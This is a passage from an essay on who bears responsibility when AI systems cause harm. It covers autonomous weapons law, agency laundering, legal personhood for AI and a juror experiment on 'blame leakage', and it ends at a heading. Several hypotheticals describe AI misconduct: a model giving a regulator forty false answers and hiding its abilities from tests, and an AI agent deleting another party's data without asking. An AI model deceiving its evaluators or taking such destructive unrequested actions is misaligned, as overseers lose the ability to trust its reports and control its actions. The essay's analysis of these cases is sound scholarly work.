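Command responsibility looks like a way to prosecute the colonel who never read the tests. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they failed to exercise proper control over those forces. The commanders must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing crimes or about to do so, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or to report them for investigation and prosecution.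 "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the one in Article 30.

Command responsibility requires that forces under the colonel's control committed a crime, and only the drone attacked the lorries. If the drone has no mens rea, it killed nineteen people without committing a crime, so the colonel had no crime to prevent or report.

Suppose instead that lawyers treat the drone's aims as intent. Then there might be an underlying crime, but the law would be treating the drone as a soldier. The court can only try human beings, and it makes little sense to require the colonel to hand the drone over to the military police. The colonel would also be accused of failing to restrain the drone rather than of launching the attack, which sounds less serious and may well be easier to defend against.

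Functional intent does not solve this problem by itself, since a drone whose behaviour was adapted to destroying the lorries need not have had a guilty mind. Legislators could avoid the dilemma by creating a new offence that holds commanders responsible for what their weapons do as if soldiers had done it. The offence could require proof only of the physical attack, with no finding about the weapon's mind. Legislators would have to make this change, because courts cannot reach the same result by interpreting Article 28 broadly.

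The gap is also smaller after the first strike. If the colonel hears about the lorries and sends the drone down the same road the next morning, the second attack is no longer unexpected. If a captain knowingly used the drone against the families, the captain committed an ordinary war crime, and the colonel may be liable for failing to prevent it.

### Blaming the commander for the deployment

The colonel can be guilty even if no subordinate is. Launching the drone was itself an attack, and the colonel chose the road, the hours and the weapon. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, made this reply in 2013, arguing that a human can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does even if no human controlled the particular engagement. According to *Human Responsibility Retained*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, the United States similarly holds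 that accountability stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve the systems.

The law of war supports this reply up to a point. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that their targets are military, and must not use weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A colonel who released the drone over a road full of refugees probably broke these rules. But the Rome Statute does not make every breach of the rules on precautions a crime, so the colonel may have acted unlawfully without being a war criminal.

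Himmelreich, whose definition of a responsibility gap Königs criticised, defends the moral half of the reply in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He rejects the assumption, on which the argument for a gap relies, that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. More generally, he suggests that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The colonel could not choose which vehicle the drone would attack, but could have kept the drone on the ground, given it a shorter stretch of road or waited until the families had passed.

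This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim about commanders, but it does not show that every commander is culpable. A colonel whose drone had passed thousands of realistic tests, and who had reliable information that the road was empty, would have controlled the launch but done nothing obviously wrong.

An army that wanted to protect its officers could also divide the work so that one office ran the tests, another approved the weapon and a third chose the road. Each could then say it relied on the others. Human Rights Watch's worry is more convincing for an army organised this way than for one in which a single colonel made all the decisions.

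### Making the state answer

A state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if no commander is convicted. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. An army's conduct counts as the state's, even if soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The articles don't generally require fault, although a particular obligation may. A state that commits a wrongful act owes full reparation.

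A government would therefore gain little by claiming that the drone decided for itself. If a disobedient soldier's acts still count as acts of the state, it would be strange if the acts of a drone the army launched did not.

Proving a breach is harder. The law forbids making civilians the object of an attack, and the government will say the drone was aiming at what it had classified as armoured vehicles. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake means the state broke no rule, or only that no individual is guilty of a crime.

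A finding about the drone's functional intent could count against the government here. Suppose its logs showed that it attacked the lorries because its training had rewarded it for destroying large vehicles of any kind. It would then be wrong to call the attack a malfunction, since the drone did what the army's contractor had trained it to do. Using this evidence would not require treating the drone as a soldier.

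The government might also plead force majeure, a defence for unforeseen events beyond a state's control that make it materially impossible to comply. A state that has assumed the risk of the event cannot use this defence. An army whose own tests showed two errors in every hundred would struggle to call the error unforeseen, but one that had done few tests might find it easier. This gives governments an incentive to test less, unless the law also requires testing.

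Conventional weapons show how a technical explanation can work in practice. In October 2015, a crewed American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The American military attributed the attack to human errors made worse by equipment failures. It concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and disciplined sixteen of them, but said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, the United States eventually paid the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

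In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Rebecca Crootof accepts that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She thinks criminal law is the wrong tool for such cases, much as it was for the accidents of the Industrial Revolution, which led courts to develop modern tort law. She instead proposes "war torts", which would make states responsible for serious violations of the law of war by their weapons.

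That proposal required a violation, so a government could still argue that an honest mistake was not one. In a later article, *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes that states pay for harm to civilians from lawful as well as unlawful acts of war. The families in the lorries would have a claim even if the colonel had done nothing wrong and the drone's error was reasonable.

War torts would most fully meet the families' need for compensation, but no treaty has created them. The existing law of state responsibility is difficult for victims to enforce. The International Court of Justice held in 2012 that a state keeps its immunity from lawsuits in another country's courts even when its armed forces have committed war crimes. The army will also usually hold the drone's logs and can keep them secret. Even if the state pays, taxpayers bear the cost, and neither the colonel nor the officials who approved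 the drone have to answer personally.

### The no-transfer rule

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Much of the work takes place in its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, or GGE on LAWS. The group began drafting guiding principles in 2018, and the treaty's members adopted eleven in 2019. According to Article 36 (2019), a British organisation that works on weapons law, the final version added only one paragraph to the 2018 version.

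The second principle in the GGE on LAWS's *Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The no-transfer rule comes from this principle. Under that rule, no finding about a machine reduces the responsibility of the people behind it.

The experts' later drafts made the rule longer. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which they debated in March 2026, says that states, parties to armed conflicts and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" under applicable international law for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It adds that the law of war binds these states, parties and individuals, "not … machines".

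Under the rule, the colonel cannot avoid responsibility for the nineteen deaths just by saying that the drone is responsible. But the draft holds people responsible only for their own decisions, and only under existing law. If the Rome Statute does not punish a reckless commander, the rule doesn't change that.

Its reasoning is also incomplete. Sparrow would agree that a machine cannot be accountable, but he concludes that nobody is, so ruling out the machine isn't enough to show that people remain responsible. A ban on transferring responsibility to a machine also doesn't clearly prevent the machine's behaviour from reducing a person's responsibility. A colonel who says "the drone had passed every test, and I had no reason to expect this" is claiming to be less culpable without trying to blame the drone.

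Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* argues that the guiding principles need a mechanism for assigning accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the no-transfer wording in March, but maintained that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon.

Other parts of the March draft were meant to provide that control. Under them, states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit where and how long they operate, and prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission through real-time learning without human intervention. The restriction on learning would remove much of Matthias's problem, at least while the weapon is in use. The draft would also require states to investigate possible violations of the law and encourage them to provide interfaces that operators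 can understand.

These duties could make someone culpable who would otherwise have an excuse. If the colonel's army had to test the drone in realistic conditions and explain the results to its officers, a colonel who ignored the tests could not plead ignorance so easily. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged governments to keep such provisions in the draft report of July 2026, particularly a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

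The experts agreed on a report in early September, but only after heavy editing. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text during the last fifteen hours and deleted the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. They also removed references to ethical considerations and to human review of targets selected by AI, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers to the closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

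Most of the deletions in these reports concern control, and a rule that people remain accountable is weaker without control. If nobody has to review the drone's targets, there is no reviewer who should have noticed the lorries. If the drone need not be predictable, the colonel has a better excuse for failing to predict what it did.

Some governments also wanted the report to impose no new obligations. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye's delegate said that even the provisions containing "must" only reflected existing obligations, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

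### The November 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters. The campaign Stop Killer Robots announced that 98 states supported a binding instrument, but Jurist describes the 98 as states that supported one or were open to negotiating it.

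The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war covers these weapons. Neither position requires rejecting the no-transfer rule, which the United States accepts. The two sides disagree about whether people's existing duties are enough to make that rule effective. The colonel's case suggests that they are not, because a commander can take a serious risk with civilians' lives without committing a crime under the Rome Statute.

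The conference worked by consensus, so a single state could block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. Supporters had begun the week with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen had shrunk to a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

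The conference adopted that weaker version. The group of experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Løvold thinks governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere, because Russia and the United States can each still veto any protocol the experts produce.

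## How blaming the machine can shield the people behind it

The no-transfer rule is meant to stop people from using machines to escape responsibility. They could try this in at least three ways. They could blame the machine for a mistake, let it make a decision so that nobody asks them for their own reasons, or persuade legislators to make it pay in their place. None of these strictly requires anyone to believe that the machine intended anything.

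### The computer as an excuse

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, warned in 1996 that people were becoming less accountable as computers took over their work. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates and updates her argument.

Suppose a bank replaces the manager who decides on loans with a program that scores applications. A shopkeeper who was turned down used to be able to ask the manager why. Now the program is the immediate cause of each rejection, and it takes the manager's place as the thing to blame. A clerk tells the shopkeeper that the computer rejected the application, and the shopkeeper goes home with that explanation. Nissenbaum worried that once people have one explanation for a harm, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated". Here, nobody asks about the people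 at the bank who chose the program, set the passing score and decided not to review borderline cases.

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet causes a death without intending it. The comparison suits a loan-scoring program better than a language model that picks false answers to influence an examiner. But her conclusion that the people behind the machine are still responsible holds even if the machine has aims. A hired killer intends the death, and we don't blame the person who hired him any less for it.

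A company can also protect itself by denying that its machine had any aim. Nissenbaum listed "bugs" as a separate barrier to accountability, because programmers described errors as a natural hazard of any large system and nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, since statistical models always make some mistakes. In their hypothetical example, when a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy misses a patient's tumour, its engineers can reply that it is performing as promised. If its accuracy falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug.

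The reply about the 94% is sometimes reasonable. If the best available doctors manage 90%, a patient whose tumour the system misses may have no grounds for complaint against its makers. But people decided that 94% was good enough, and they should be able to explain why.

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and pointed to one by which COMPAS showed no bias. The definitions do conflict, but people still had to choose which one COMPAS should satisfy.

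The developer whose model gave a regulator forty false answers could say that the model had deceived the company too, or that language models are unreliable at describing themselves. The second excuse may well work better, because a technical limitation sounds less alarming than deliberate deception. A regulator that avoided all talk of intent would therefore not stop the developer from blaming its model, and might even help it do so.

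These excuses do not always succeed. Air Canada tried a version of the first when a customer sued over its chatbot's advice, and it failed. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have dismissed unfair discrimination by algorithms as a bug or an inherent property of machine learning, but many treated it as something developers ought to fix. Whether people accept an error as inevitable depends partly on what they have come to expect of the engineers.

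### The nearest person takes the blame

The maker of a system can also escape blame when people blame another human instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

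The conditions for blaming an operator usually develop gradually. Designers automate most of a job and leave a person to watch for problems. The person gets bored and loses practice. When something goes wrong, they may have only a few seconds to understand the situation and take over. If they fail, the accident looks like their mistake because they were the last person who could have prevented it.

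In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They also criticised the company for doing too little to keep its safety operators attentive. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The car's safety operator, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

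The operator did deserve some blame, which makes this a less clear example. But her carelessness doesn't explain why Uber's software couldn't handle a common kind of pedestrian, or why Uber relied on one person to stay alert for hours with little to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an earlier case in which the operator had a better excuse. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, contributing to the deaths of three. One operator testified that the machine produced so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that she had learned to ignore them, so she didn't notice when it was set to give an overdose. The causes also included software errors, inadequate testing and exaggerated claims about reliability, and the investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

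Cooper and colleagues make a similar complaint about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature. They say manufacturers can accuse users of misusing a product even when its interface or advertising was unclear or misleading about how to use it.

Because of moral crumple zones, insisting that AI is only a tool, as some people propose, does not by itself move blame to the right person. We usually hold the person using a tool responsible for what they do with it. If a company's trading agent breaks the law, calling the agent a tool directs attention to the employee who typed the request, although the developer may have known much more about the risk.

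### Agency laundering

People can also use a machine to avoid giving their reasons. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, introduce the idea with an example from a university department. The head of department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to, but doesn't want to argue with the people who teach it. She appoints a committee of colleagues who she knows also want to abolish it. When the teachers complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

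On their definition, a person launders their agency when all of the following are true:

1. The person is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They ensure that a process, a system or someone else helps to cause what happens in it.
3. They present this process as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, they hide how far they caused the result themselves.
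5. They therefore fail to account properly for something that they are responsible for.

The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. If the head of department had appointed the same committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she would owe her colleagues only an explanation for appointing it. In the original story, she also owes them her reasons for abolishing the subject, and the committee lets her avoid giving them. This is wrong even if abolishing the subject was a good idea.

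Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to Houston's school district, which set out in 2012 to dismiss its least effective teachers. It used software called EVAAS that estimates how much each teacher adds to pupils' test scores. In the first three years, 20% to 25% of the teachers rated ineffective lost their jobs. Teachers could not check their scores, because the software was proprietary. The district refused to correct individual mistakes, because it would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed other teachers' scores. In 2017, a federal court agreed that the district had violated the teachers' right to due process.

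The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Even if it is, measuring pupils' progress is different from measuring how good a teacher is. The American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on test scores. The district had little basis for telling teachers that it had dismissed them for being ineffective.

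The Houston district benefited from EVAAS's apparent neutrality, which is almost the opposite of intent. Nobody needed to claim that the software wanted to dismiss anyone. Uber also benefited from the apparent neutrality of its "surge" prices, which rise when passengers outnumber drivers. Uber tells drivers when it expects higher prices, so more of them come to work and the higher prices can disappear. Uber designed the pricing system and sent the messages that brought the drivers in, but its co-founder Travis Kalanick said that the market set the price. Rubel and colleagues do not object in the same way to messages telling drivers that they are close to their earnings goal, because Uber is open about using these to keep them working.

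A company can also launder its agency by denying its own intent. In 2017, ProPublica found that Facebook's automated advertising system let advertisers target people in a category called "Jew hater". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that the company had never intended or anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was probably true, but her reply didn't explain why Facebook had built a system that approved audiences with so little human review, which saved it money on reviewers.

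They argue that claiming a responsibility gap can be laundering. Suppose the maker of Matthias's robot dog sold it without properly testing whether it might knock over a toddler. If the maker then says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have anticipated the injury, it draws attention away from its decision to skip the tests. A maker that had tested the dog thoroughly and published the results could say the same thing truthfully, so not everyone who claims such a gap is laundering.

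The regulator's case could easily become one of laundering. Suppose the developer suspects that its model has hidden abilities and has another AI model run the safety tests because it expects that model to be lenient. The evaluator passes the developer's model, and the developer presents this as an independent assessment. "The evaluator judged the model to be safe" would be accurate, but it would serve the same purpose as the head of department's committee.

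One way to prevent laundering is to make a person give reasons that don't rely on the machine. Eric Loomis's judge mentioned a COMPAS score when sentencing him. In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores only if other, independent factors supported the sentence. Rubel and colleagues consider this a good example of keeping responsibility with the court. A judge who has been swayed by a score can still find other reasons afterwards, but the defendant can at least challenge those reasons on appeal.

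### What happens when the machine has to pay

Legal personhood would let a machine own property, owe duties and be sued in its own name. Legislators can grant it to whatever they like, so they wouldn't have to establish anything about the machine's mind first. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River one in 2017.

Mejia (2025), in *Persona Ex Machina*, describes the problem that personhood for machines is supposed to solve. The more independently machines act, the less we can attribute their actions to owners and users, and the ordinary rules of liability don't apply to a machine because it isn't a person. The machine's lack of personhood is less of a problem than it sounds, because a dog isn't a legal person either, and the victim of a bite can sue its owner.

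In paragraph 59 of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a special status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was not binding, and it listed this status as one of several possible solutions.

Suppose a developer supplies an AI system that controls the valves in a chemical plant. Each year there is a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the neighbours $200 million, so the average loss is $4 million a year. Extra testing would cost the developer $1 million a year and cut the chance of an accident to 0.5%, which would reduce the average loss to $1 million a year. The testing is worth paying for because it would prevent an average of $3 million in losses each year, but whether the developer pays for it depends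 on who would have to compensate the neighbours.

| Who is liable | Most that the neighbours can recover | Developer's average yearly cost without testing | Developer's average yearly cost with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, which has ample funds | $200 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Only the system, which owns $5 million | $5 million | $100,000 | $1,025,000 |
| Only the system, with $200 million of insurance | $200 million | $4 million | $2 million |
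| Both the system and the developer | $200 million | $4 million | $2 million |

If only the system is liable and it owns $5 million, the developer saves $925,000 a year by skipping the tests. After an accident, the neighbours would recover 2.5% of their losses, the system would be bankrupt, and the developer could start another one. These figures assume that the developer supplies the system's money and pays for its insurance, and that the insurer charges a premium equal to the average loss, with a discount for testing.

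The same thing can happen without legal personhood. If the developer were liable but had only $50 million, its average yearly cost would be $1 million without testing and $1.25 million with it, so it would skip the tests too. Companies already put risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. The problem is making a party with too little money solely liable, and legal personhood for machines would be a new way to do that.

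In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the law professors Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant argued against making machines legal persons because they expected people to use them to shield themselves from liability. In principle, courts can "pierce the veil" of an artificial person and make the people behind it pay, but they do this rarely and unpredictably.

The International Tin Council shows how a legal person can shield those behind it. Several governments had set it up to support the price of tin. When the price collapsed in 1985, the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the governments, but the British courts held that the debts belonged to the council alone. The council was a new kind of legal person, and the judges could find no rule that would make its members pay.

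A court could do little else to a bankrupt machine. In *How Do We Hold AI Itself Accountable*, a summary of the joint work, Bryson argues that human justice works for "organisms like ourselves". A bankrupt person can still apologise or go to prison, and most people would do a lot to avoid prison. Such things could deter a machine only if it cared about them.

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in fields including robotics, law and medicine sent the Commission an open letter calling the idea "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). By June the letter had 257 signatories (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). They argued that a robot with a status modelled on a human being's might acquire human rights. This isn't very convincing, because a legislature can decide which rights to grant, and no one thinks a company can vote. Their objection to using companies as the model was better. They pointed out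 that a company has people behind it to represent and direct it (UP' Magazine). A robot might have nobody to appear in court for it, unless the law required someone to.

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, as Idaho did in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, finds from legislative records and conversations with state representatives that legislators treated human genetics as the test for personhood. Liability does not seem to have been their main concern. Laws like these prevent a developer from making its system the defendant, but they don't make anyone else liable. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would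 deny AI systems personhood and also assign responsibility for harm to the people who own, use or make them.

Legal personhood could also obscure human responsibility even when victims are compensated in full, because it might distract people from asking who built the AI system. This objection is closer to Nissenbaum's worry than to Bryson's.

### The case for sanctions on the system

The objections so far assume that there is someone to hold responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with systems that have no such person. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. An owner might also hide behind anonymous shell companies, or volunteers around the world might have written the code. A rule that every system must have a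 responsible owner would not help the victim if no one can find the owner.

Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. Ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad and hard to identify, so courts allow a claimant to sue the ship itself. If nobody defends it, the court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. None of this requires anyone to believe that ships are conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could similarly seize an AI agent's funds, "arrest" its software or cancel a registration it needs to do business.

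Seizing a ship works because ships are valuable and hard to copy. Leibo and colleagues concede that an AI agent could copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as dishonest directors close a company to escape its debts and open another. They propose permanent identities for agents, records of which agent created which, and deposits that an agent would lose if it misbehaved. These measures would need considerable enforcement, and the agents that are hardest to trace would be the least likely to register.

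Leibo and colleagues also want AI agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do, an idea borrowed from Roman law. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability for that business was limited to the fund. That limit is exactly the kind of shield that Bryson fears. A modern version would protect victims only if the capital or insurance were large enough or the owner remained liable for the rest.

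In 2010, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy made a parallel case for criminal law. He argued that an AI system could be guilty of a crime if it carried out the forbidden act and had the required knowledge or intent, which he defined by how the system processes information. Its punishment might be deletion or a period out of service. Hallevy wanted this liability to add to that of programmers and users, not replace it.

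In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered what to do when a machine causes serious harm and no human has committed a crime. They thought that punishing the machine could express society's condemnation, and that the prospect of losing a valuable system could make developers more careful, but they preferred less drastic changes, such as requiring a named person to take responsibility for a system. Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor argued in 2024 that, in such cases, the law should focus more on deterring machines than on finding someone to blame. A penalty can change the behaviour of a system that weighs the advantages and disadvantages of its actions, as long as the penalty is included in its calculations.

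This form of deterrence does not depend on suffering, so it avoids Bryson's objection. But someone, normally the developer, has to make the system take the penalty into account. If the developer can do that, it can usually train the system to avoid the harmful conduct directly. The argument for this kind of deterrence is stronger for an agent that already acts to protect its own money, though such an agent would also have a reason to hide what it had done.

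Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that people make too much of a computer's immunity to social punishment. He treats punishment as only a means of improving behaviour, and notes that a company can monitor a computer far more closely than an employee and replace every copy of a faulty model at once. This is a good reason not to insist on making machines suffer. But the argument depends on the company wanting to find and fix the fault, and liability is one of the main reasons it would.

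*Beyond Personhood* (2025) notes that some scholars think limited legal standing for AI would deter negligent design, while others fear that it would shield the humans involved. They disagree less than the word "personhood" suggests, because both could be right about different laws. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, an online forum post, describes a law professor's proposal to treat personhood as a bundle of rights, which legislators need not grant all at once. Letting victims sue a system as well as its developer would give them another source of money, but letting them sue only the system could leave them with almost nothing.

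### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Blaming one party doesn't usually reduce another's share of the blame, though many people who worry about blaming machines seem to assume it does. Rubel and colleagues recall a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain is convicted of criminal negligence, but his guilt doesn't reduce what his employer has to pay for the lost lives and property.

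Companies and their employees can also be guilty of the same crime. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Two employees went to prison, one for more than three years and the other for seven. It would be fair to say that the cars deceived regulators, but that would not have helped Volkswagen, because investigators could show that people had designed the cars to do it.

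Victims cannot normally recover more than they lost. If the valve-control system pays the neighbours $5 million, the developer owes them $195 million instead of $200 million. The neighbours are no worse off, because they receive the full $200 million either way.

What another party did can still affect how much blame someone deserves. An employer whose accountant forged the books so skilfully that no reasonable audit would have caught it is less culpable than one who never checked them. The forgery matters because it is evidence about what the employer could have known, not because the accountant has used up some of the blame. The forty false answers would likewise be evidence about what the developer could have known. If the regulator found that the model had hidden its abilities from every competent test, this would support the developer's claim that it could not have known, but if the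 developer had skipped those tests, the same finding about the model's intent would not reduce its blame.

So blame is not a fixed sum in principle, and compensation is one only in a harmless sense. But journalists, prosecutors and the public have limited attention. Uber's safety operator was convicted while Uber faced no charges, though her guilt didn't rule out charging the company too. If people tend to stop looking once they have found one culprit, as Nissenbaum thought, then blaming a machine could protect its makers even though it shouldn't. Experiments can test whether people do this.

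## What experiments show about where blame goes

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases where an AI system had played some part in a $100,000 loss. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the system, the company that deployed it and the system itself. They then learned that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Comparing the two answers shows where the jurors moved the fault they had first assigned to the system.

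In one of the four cases, a shopkeeper and a restaurant owner share a web server. The restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. The system finds the server full, assumes old order data is useless and deletes it without asking. Most of that data belongs to the shop. The shopkeeper had set up the server and ignored two emails recommending backups. The other cases concern a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that leads to a hospital stay, and a leaked novel. Each juror judged two of the four cases.

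Of the jurors who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one. One juror gave it 2% of the fault and another gave it 65%. Jurors blamed the system in 37% of their answers about the deleted data and 40% of those about the novel. The figures were 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan, two cases in which the company had not contributed to the harm.

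The juror who gave the system 65% of the fault for the deleted data put no separate blame on the company, reasoning that the company wasn't directly involved in the deletion. That is the reaction Nissenbaum feared. Another juror gave the system 35% in the same case, but explained that the system could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. This juror seems to have blamed the system partly as a way of blaming the company.

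### How much blame leaks

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for fault that people first assign to an AI system and then shift to its user or victim instead of its deployer. To measure it, they used two baselines for what the second answer would look like without leakage.

The case of the leaked novel shows the difference. An author emails his unpublished book to a friend who works as an editor. The editor uploads it to an AI system to get feedback, and the company trains the system on the upload, as it does by default. Strangers then get long passages out of the system and post them online, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. One juror, whom the researchers call P033, answered as follows:

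| | Author (victim) | Company (deployer) | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P033's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| No leak, if the company absorbs the system's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| No leak, if everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| P033's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under the first measure, the company should take over all of the system's 15%. By that standard, the author's share is 15 points too high and the editor's is 10 points too high, so 25 points have leaked. This is more than the system's 15 because P033 also reduced the company's own share from 40% to 30%.

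The only assumption behind the second measure is that the three remaining shares should keep their proportions. The first answer gave the three parties 85% between them, so dividing each share by 0.85 brings the total back to 100%. The author's 10%, for example, becomes 11.8%. In the second answer, the author's share is 13.2 points above its rescaled value and the editor's is 3.8 points above its own, for a total leak of 17 points.

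Suppose a court deducts the author's own share from his compensation and makes each defendant pay only for its own fault. If the company had been assigned the system's share of the fault, the author could have claimed $55,000 from the company and $35,000 from the editor. With P033's second answer, he could claim $30,000 from the company and $45,000 from the editor. If the editor has no money, the author would get $30,000 instead of $55,000.

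Jurors gave the system some fault in 97 answers. By the first measure, blame leaked in 71 of these, or 73%. It leaked only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. The second measure can't be applied to two answers that gave the system all the fault. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of the remaining 95, or 27%.

The 73% figure is easy to misread because the first measure counts an answer as a leak even if the juror only scaled up the original shares. Juror P099, for example, gave the same first answer as P033, then assigned 12% to the author, 47% to the company and 41% to the editor. American courts often reallocate shares this way when one wrongdoer is bankrupt or immune from being sued, so P099's reasoning is not unusual. Such an answer should count as leakage only if the company ought to answer for everything its system does, as an employer answers for an employee.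 The 27% figure is better evidence that some people turn against users and victims once they can no longer blame the machine.

Leaks were also less common among all jurors, since most never blamed the system. Of the 389 valid answers, 18% leaked by the first measure and 7% by the second.

Some jurors may have been right to move the system's share of the blame to the user. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the system came from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, where the company had done nothing to cause the harm.

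The experiment also had no comparison group that answered a second time with the system still on the list, so some of the changes could have come from people simply reconsidering their answers. No group started with only three parties either, although real jurors would, because a court would not ask them to assign a percentage of the blame to a machine. The jurors in the experiment all had university degrees, worked alone from a paragraph of text, and had passed a quiz on the legal meaning of fault that led 94 other people to give up. All the harms were unintentional, and in every case one company both developed and deployed the system, so the experiment can't show how people divide blame between a developer and a separate deployer.

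### Seeing a mind in the machine

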